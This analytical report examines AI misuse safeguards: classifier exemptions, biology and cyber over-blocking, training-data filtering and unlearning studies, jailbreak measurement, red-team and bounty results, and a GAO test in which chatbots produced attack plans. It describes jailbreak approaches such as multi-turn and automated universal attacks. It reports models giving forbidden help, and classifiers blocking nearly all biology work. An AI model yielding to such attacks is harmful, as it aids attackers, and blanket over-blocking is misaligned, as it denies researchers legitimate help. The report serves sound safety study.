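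OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios reports that the company gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers biologists a less restricted service at selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before approving an institution, OpenAI reviews its biosafety, security controls and intended use. The models can then give more detail on dual-use subjects, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, though OpenAI keeps some blocks in place.

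To get an exemption, a terrorist would have to pass checks on applicants rather than get around a technical safeguard. A person with no laboratory, employer or research record is unlikely to pass, however clever their prompts. But every exemption creates an account with fewer safeguards, which someone could steal or an insider could misuse. In February 2026, a single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users exempt from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred people elsewhere also had exemptions. Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers to people with security clearances on classified US government networks.

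Anthropic used to exempt large organisations as a whole, but since November 2025 it has exempted only the individual employees who need it. It also pays outside firms to search criminal marketplaces for leaked access keys, particularly those of organisations with exemptions. Protection still depends heavily on the customer's own security.

### What the safeguards cost honest users

The safeguards initially burdened biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that getting the classifier right first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes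 comically" broad.

Dangerous requests are hard to tell from harmless ones partly because medicine and weapons work overlap in areas well beyond vaccines. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also points out that sophisticated attackers can disguise their work as ordinary research. It therefore blocks a margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, and a wider margin blocks more honest users.

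Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, retrained the classifier, and cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Help Net Security later reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If the two reductions can be combined, biology blocks have fallen to about 9 per cent of their level at launch, but Anthropic measured the reductions at different times and on somewhat different services.

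Professional biologists gained much less. After the August update, Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The gap is small because few of the tasks trigger a block, so it can understate the effect on a virologist, whose questions may trigger blocks all day.

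Security researchers have had a similar experience. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier it added in July flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the company reduced these false alarms by 60 per cent in September, partly by allowing Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in software but not to write attacks that exploit them. With Fable 5.2, blocks on cybersecurity requests fell by about another 60 per cent. The classifiers still block some of the work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems.

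The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a scientist can trigger a block by attaching a paper. After a block, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and it may be blocked again if it still contains the original request. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, to discourage people from probing the safeguards in bulk. Users can report mistaken blocks, which the company says it uses to refine the classifiers.

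Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, though they block about 55 per cent less overall. That is possible if the new classifiers are better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. But a provider can also reduce false alarms by letting more requests through. Testers can find out which happened by trying to break the safeguards, but not from the number of blocks alone.

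Exemptions help some of the people whom safeguards hinder, mainly those at established institutions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but its programme for biologists is open only to selected institutions. An independent researcher, or a small laboratory without a service agreement, has to use the public version.

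## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so a jailbreak should have nothing to extract. Unlearning tries to achieve the same result after training, by altering the model until it can no longer use the dangerous knowledge it learned. A model that lacks this knowledge still lacks it if its weights are stolen, whereas a thief can run a stolen model without its classifiers.

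### Unlearning

Researchers usually test both methods with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and unlearning papers such as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still use it. The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless on its own, so researchers can publish them. If a safeguard lowers a model's score, the model has probably also lost some of the related dangerous knowledge, but the score doesn't show whether the model could help anyone make a weapon.

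Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, RMU, which trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes random when it processes dangerous text and stays the same when it processes anything else. Such methods lower the scores, but later tests showed that they mostly hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a detailed public study of filtering, reports that further training consistently undid earlier attempts to make safeguards permanent, in several hundred small updates to the weights or fewer. In the study's own tests, a newer technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, failed after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company adapting such a model to its own business could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

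Some WMDP questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions, against 25 per cent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started with scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as close to weapons knowledge. They used a language model to search about 15,000 of them for technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, because a term used throughout biology would flag too much. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

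A computer then searched some 410 million documents for the terms, which takes very little computing. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. In tests the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

A small language model can then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. It checks long documents in pieces and excludes the whole document if any piece fails. The researchers made up for the missing text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts. The most thorough version of the procedure increased the computing needed for training by less than 1 per cent.

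### What the filtered models lost

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a short final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that were harmless. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give about 25 on each test.

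| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

Both filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the harder biology test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the non-profit that led the work, describes the best results as near random chance, which is true only of the harder test. The filtered models lost little general knowledge, even though the filters removed a lot of harmless text.

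The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for up to 10,000 further steps on 305 million tokens from the labelled WMDP papers. The filtered models improved, but according to EleutherAI they still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best of the older methods.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing, and conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The cost may be slightly higher, given the gap that EleutherAI reports, but not by enough to stop anyone.

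O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the documents to be harder to get than the computing. WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and choosing truly dangerous documents takes the expertise an attacker may be hoping to get from the model. But nobody knows how good the documents would have to be. With a closed model, the attacker would also need to steal the weights or get the documents past the checks on a customisation service.

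### Anthropic's results and larger models

Anthropic has also tried filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut the model's lead over random guessing on WMDP questions by 33 per cent. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent, while the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8 per cent. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model's low score suggests it knew little about the subject to begin with, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. The company left open whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

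The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, sorted artificial test documents better than five other kinds of classifier, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When the researchers used it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

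Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and filtered it from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens, so a news report could lose a few medical phrases and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters.

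This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but size also helps the attacker, because larger models in Rathi and Radford's tests needed less further training to catch up, as a share of their original training. Unlearning was easier to reverse. At the largest size, a model treated with RMU caught up on one-thirteenth as many tokens as one whose developers had removed medical tokens from the start.

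### What filtering leaves behind

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Anyone who can provide the right document, or connect the model to a search engine that finds it, can therefore supply some of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

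The researchers reply that a model adds little if its user could have found the same document. This is a good answer for simple facts, but less convincing when the user has the paper and can't understand it, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers. The experiment doesn't settle how much a model would help such a user, since its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. On a closed model, the provider's classifiers may still catch the text the user supplies.

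A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Developers can't delete all the chemistry and biology from which a dangerous fact follows, and Rathi and Radford point out that some text builds an ability without containing the knowledge itself. Even small amounts of text that the filter misses can matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents. The models in these experiments were too weak to show how well a frontier model could infer the missing information.

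Filtering probably works better for biology than for cyber attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, and not on general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak. Skill at attacking software comes largely from skill at writing and debugging it, and no developer of a coding assistant would filter out the text that teaches those skills.

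Filtering may also make a model less useful to biologists. O'Brien and colleagues found little damage to school and college biology, but they left virology out of that comparison because it overlapped too much with WMDP. Virology is where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss. Refusal training can't easily make up for a crude filter. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models readily learned to refuse medical questions but were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would struggle to make such a model answer some virology questions and refuse others.

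Roland and colleagues propose a way to keep the knowledge for those who need it. During training, text on a subject such as virology mainly changes a small add-on module, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for a vaccine laboratory. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version, so producing five versions with modules takes a fifth as much training. In tests on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and was harder than unlearning to reverse with a small amount of further training. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability.

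*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that is less affected by labelling mistakes, because unlabelled dangerous text still tends to change the removable part of the model. If such methods work at full scale, an arrangement like Anthropic's Fable and Mythos could be based on a real difference in knowledge.

### What the companies do

Most frontier developers do some basic filtering of their training data, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had mentioned it by August 2025. None had said precisely what it had removed, how much, or what effect this had. EleutherAI attributes the lack of detail to competition and fear of copyright lawsuits.

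OpenAI's *gpt oss* says that the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, using filters it had already used for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. The company then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, and OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* reports that it still fell short of the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that was due to the filter and how much to the model's limited general ability.

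The strongest closed models evidently still have dangerous knowledge despite filtering. Anthropic is on O'Brien's list, yet Claude Opus 4 helped people in the company's weapons-planning trial, and the company later judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. Either the filters let a lot through, or the models can infer much of what is missing. Either way, protection still depends on refusals, classifiers and control over who gets access.

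### Specialised biological models

Some AI models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Protein language models, for example, learn patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights, so their preferred safeguard has been to leave out data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

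Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about those proteins but barely affected their other predictions. Further training on the missing data, most of which is public, restored nearly all of the lost performance at little cost. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also warns that models can retain knowledge that was supposedly removed. These tests measure predictions about viruses, and nobody has yet established how such predictions relate to the ability to cause harm.

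The protein models learned little about a family of viruses unless they had trained on that family. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see some promise in restricting access to the most sensitive data, which would make the missing knowledge harder to add later. Restricting access can work only for data that is not already public.

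## How hard is it to get past the biological and chemical safeguards?

The strongest closed models still contain much dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, so preventing misuse depends on how well refusals and classifiers work. British government testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tried, though the best-defended models took them hours rather than minutes. Most terrorists would probably need far longer, unless someone else had already found a method and shared it.

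### Three ways to measure a jailbreak

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that draw a forbidden answer. It is convenient because a computer can send thousands of prompts and mark the replies. But the rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose, and a low rate offers little comfort if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

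1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. The real chance is probably lower, because a safeguard that blocks one version of a question tends to block similar versions.

A single answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Red-teamers, the experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, therefore also record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of forbidden questions. Xander Davies, who leads a team of red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses this time as his main measure in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) but calls it "pretty rough".

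A quick jailbreak doesn't show that the model's answers are useful. They can be wrong, or they can be correct but too technical for anyone except a trained virologist to follow. Testers can check accuracy by comparing the answers with those of a similar model that has no safeguards. They need a trial with human participants to find out whether a novice could use the answers.

These measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose testers send two systems the same 1,000 prompts about all kinds of harm. System A gives 300 forbidden answers, a success rate of 30 per cent for the testers. Nearly all of those answers are insults or bad financial advice, because the provider has put its best classifier on biology, where an expert needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. System B gives 20 forbidden answers, or 2 per cent, but it has no biology classifier, and an expert gets past its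 refusals in ten minutes. System B looks safer by success rate, yet System A is much harder to misuse for a biological weapon. If System B is also bad at biology, it may not be very dangerous either, but testers couldn't tell that from either measure.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, often with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they examined. The report and Davies's talk both show that the time this took varied enormously.

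| What was compared | Faster to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes (older model) | over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Two recent models from different providers, biology | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, different subjects | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biology) |

The institute's claim that the newer model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak comes from comparing it with the older one. The testers used an already public jailbreak on the older model but had to invent their own for the newer one. Each figure describes one search, so luck may explain some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain a factor of 40. The testers also had six more months of practice by the second test, which makes the improvement more impressive.

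The institute says the jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards could still have been useful if getting past them had left the attacker with a confused or evasive model. However, the institute warns that getting an answer from a model doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

More capable models don't seem to be much better at resisting misuse. The institute ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked many models, and it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a difficult science test. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so this is only indirect evidence about biology. But it fits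 what the testers saw in their own work, where robustness depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into building and testing its defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the classifier that monitors it hasn't been improved to match.

Spending on safeguards evidently makes a difference, but a company that neglects them won't gain them just by improving its models. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems in the institute's tests. An attacker who can choose between providers will choose one whose system is this easy to jailbreak, provided its model is good enough.

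Safeguards may cover chemical weapons less well than biological ones. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biology, partly because companies build some classifiers for a single subject. It doesn't give a separate time for chemistry, so we can't assume that getting an answer about nerve agents would also take seven hours. Safeguards can have gaps within a subject too, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

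### Results for 2026 models

Most of the public evidence for 2026 on how long experts take to jailbreak models is about cyber attacks. Up to late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog listed no post devoted to the time needed to jailbreak a new model on biology. In February, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, expert hours will become a poorer measure of difficulty, because less skilled people could use a computer to search for jailbreaks.

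In its cyber tests, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. According to a secondhand report from Penligent, a security vendor, every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch also found universal cyber jailbreaks. These results suggest that a determined expert team can still expect to get past safeguards, but they don't show how the same models would have held up on biology, which has usually been better defended.

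OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a much larger, automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. This effort suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, without the classifiers that surround it in use. It resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI regards those results as a rough indication because it is still changing the test.

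OpenAI reports a clearer improvement for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long exchanges. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they covered cyber rather than biology. They also measured how often jailbreaks succeed, not how much expert time they take.

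GPT-5.6 Sol did less well in an outside test of biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes results from BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, which SecureBio ran after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. Sol answered 99 per cent of the harmless prompts but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent. BioTIER tests whether a system can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones, not whether it can resist a jailbreak. Telling them apart may matter more than resisting jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for a question that the system will answer anyway.

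Sol's two scores also show the trade-off behind any refusal rate. A provider can refuse every high-risk prompt by refusing all biology, which is close to what Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. OpenAI seems to have been more permissive. We can't say whether the systems that refuse over 90 per cent are better at telling high-risk prompts from safe ones or just more cautious unless we know how many safe prompts they refuse.

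SecureBio ran its earlier tests with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, so they show the effect of refusal training alone. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that get past DNA order screening. A version without refusal training succeeded on the large majority of attempts, although SecureBio thinks an attacker would find the result inconvenient to use. The version that OpenAI planned to release refused the task outright. In open-ended conversations with SecureBio's biologists, the version without refusal training occasionally gave potentially hazardous information.

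### What the bounties can show

Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. One of Anthropic's bounties eventually produced a universal jailbreak, but the 183 people who had earlier attacked its prototype found none, after more than 16 hours each on average. That is more than twice the seven hours the institute's testers needed for the best-defended model in its comparison. The systems were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the institute's team was, but the seven-hour figure is for unusually good attackers.

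OpenAI has run a series of bounties for jailbreaks that get past its biology safeguards. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a universal jailbreak that could defeat a ten-level biology and chemistry challenge in ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions, now described as covering only biology, and kept the top prize at $25,000.

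In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into a permanent private programme. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many people had taken part, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won, and participants can't disclose this because they sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted a harder search, or equally because somebody had succeeded and it wanted to hear about the next jailbreak before anyone else.

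Winning the top prize also takes one prompt that works for every question, which is harder than what a terrorist would have to do. Five prompts that each worked for one question would serve a terrorist just as well. Even if nobody won, that would be only moderate evidence that the safeguards keep dangerous answers from a patient person. But a win would show only that the model answered the questions OpenAI chose, and most weapons projects would raise many others.

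### Cisco's figure of 88 per cent

The news article *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Its headline added that attack success rates "hit 88%", which readers would naturally take to mean that 88 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon had succeeded.

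The figure matches one in Cisco's report from May, where it means something else. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models on many kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also held a total of 1,456 longer conversations with the models, comprising 6,986 attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against six models.

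| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34 | 88 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |

The 88 per cent rate therefore applies to one model in one setting, and turning on that model's reasoning mode halved it. Most subjects had only five attacks per model, which Conley and Chang consider too few for firm conclusions about any one model. A sample that small cannot show that a given model fails 88 per cent of the time on biology.

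It is also unclear what counted as success. Each attempt in Cisco's data came labeled as a success or failure, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels. They warn against treating the success rate as a measure of actual harm. They also chose many of the prompts for their difficulty for safeguards, and they tested the underlying models rather than finished products with content filters. For biology, those filters are the main reason the institute's testers needed hours instead of minutes.

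Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers decide that a model's own safeguards aren't enough. That is a reason to read its definitions carefully, but the main finding is plausible and other evidence supports it. Most of the models did much worse when the attacker could respond to refusals, as a real attacker would. GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often in conversations as on single prompts. A provider that publishes only its single-prompt rate may be leaving out most of the failures. Amazon's Nova models failed less often in conversations, so a buyer can't multiply one rate by a fixed number to get the other.

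The July demonstration shows that refusals can fail within five turns. However, "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from a history lesson to a usable procedure, so without an expert's judgement of the answers, we can't tell how much those failures would help anyone. Constantin also mentions answers that ChatGPT gave to users who asked about poisons, and says biology experts judged some of those answers "dangerously accurate".

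### From expert testers to terrorists

The institute's times are the best available starting point for estimating how long a terrorist would need, but its testers had advantages few terrorists would have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some safeguards removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off some protections and penalties so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. Without this access, an outsider would have to rely much more on trial and error.

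The testers were also a team with experience in both attacking AI systems and biosecurity, and a terrorist group may have neither. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, though it doesn't say how much longer. If a novice took 50 times as long, the attack would take 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. That would put off many lone individuals but probably not an organisation that has already spent years on a weapons programme. A multiplier may also be misleading, because many people would never find a new universal jailbreak however long they tried.

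Biosecurity expertise also helps after the jailbreak. The institute's team could tell whether the model's answers were correct, but people who know enough to do that need the answers least. A novice who got past the refusals might not notice a mistake, and would then lose time and materials on it.

The invented example in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumed 20 weeks of evasion, or 800 hours of full-time work. The institute's seven hours is less than 1 per cent of that. For safeguards to delay a terrorist for months, most of the delay must come from things the institute's time doesn't include, such as the attacker's lack of skill, lost accounts and jailbreaks that get fixed.

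Account bans could add a lot of protection. A red-teamer with permission can fail hundreds of times without consequences, whereas a real attacker's failures leave a record with the provider. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 2 per cent chance per attempt had a 64 per cent chance of success after 50 attempts. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The attacker can open another account, but this takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice them. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so early failures may make later attempts harder. Both measures depend on the provider recognising the failures as an attack.

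Repairs limit how long a jailbreak works. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes its safeguards and tests them again. That can stop a group that needs help over many months, because its jailbreak may stop working halfway through the project. But a repair may block only the reported attack. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the companies are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

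The main weakness of using expert time as a guide is that a terrorist may not have to find a jailbreak. The institute got past one leading model's safeguards in ten minutes using a jailbreak that somebody had already published. Seven hours of expert work may be a reasonable minimum, but only for a terrorist who can't get a working jailbreak from somebody else.

Providers have some protection against this, because they will soon learn of a jailbreak that circulates openly and can fix the weakness. A private sale is harder to detect, but the buyer has to find a seller and trust that the seller isn't a fraud or an informant. The bounties may help by giving people who find jailbreaks a legal buyer. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is more than the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000 to spend. A richer group could outbid the company, and a sympathetic seller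 might charge nothing.

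## Do the safeguards stop someone planning a bombing or an attack on the power grid?

The safeguards did not stop investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. In spring 2026, the investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and sought help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four chatbots provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

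### How GAO ran the test

In one of GAO's two scenarios, the attacker wanted to kill many people with a homemade bomb. In the other, the attacker wanted to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. According to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, investigators used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used American chatbots, then randomly assigned two to each scenario. The developers didn't know about the test. GAO has not published its prompts or said which chatbot produced which plan.

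The investigators used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The safeguards on all four reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common.

GAO staff checked the plans through research, visits to the places involved and interviews with experts, without carrying them out. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of those experts, a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, confirmed that a device would detonate. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts also told GAO the attack on the grid would have an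 effect. GAO changed some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It called the plans "largely viable", meaning that the information could help with planning, not that an attack would succeed.

The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and a date chosen for an event that wasn't taking place that day. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the grid plans had some errors but the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". But only the bomb plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device.

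### What the test can't settle

GAO tested each of the four chatbots once. If each test had only an even chance of success, all four would succeed one time in 16, so investigators this skilled would probably have usually succeeded with the chatbots available that spring. But a single success is weak evidence about any one chatbot, and the two scenarios may not have been equally difficult. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between companies.

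The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The objection is serious because a federal investigator may notice a gap in a plan that a novice would miss. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That shows the safeguards failed, but not how far a less experienced person would have got.

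The most important omission is a comparison group that had only the internet. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic asked whether AI had offered any advantage over ordinary searching, GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful and said that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO therefore judged, rather than measured, that the plans would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

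Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much time the chatbots would save an attacker. The 12 hours in GAO's test included getting past the safeguards and obtaining the plan. If the same planning would otherwise take six weeks, the safeguards barely reduced the benefit of using AI. If a competent person could do it in two days with a search engine, the safeguards were just as weak, but a determined attacker would lose little time by working without the chatbot.

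### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the test. Anthropic said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can be defeated. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic also asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

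Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Google also said it expects users to follow its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities. The policy gives Google grounds to close an account, but it won't deter someone planning a murder.

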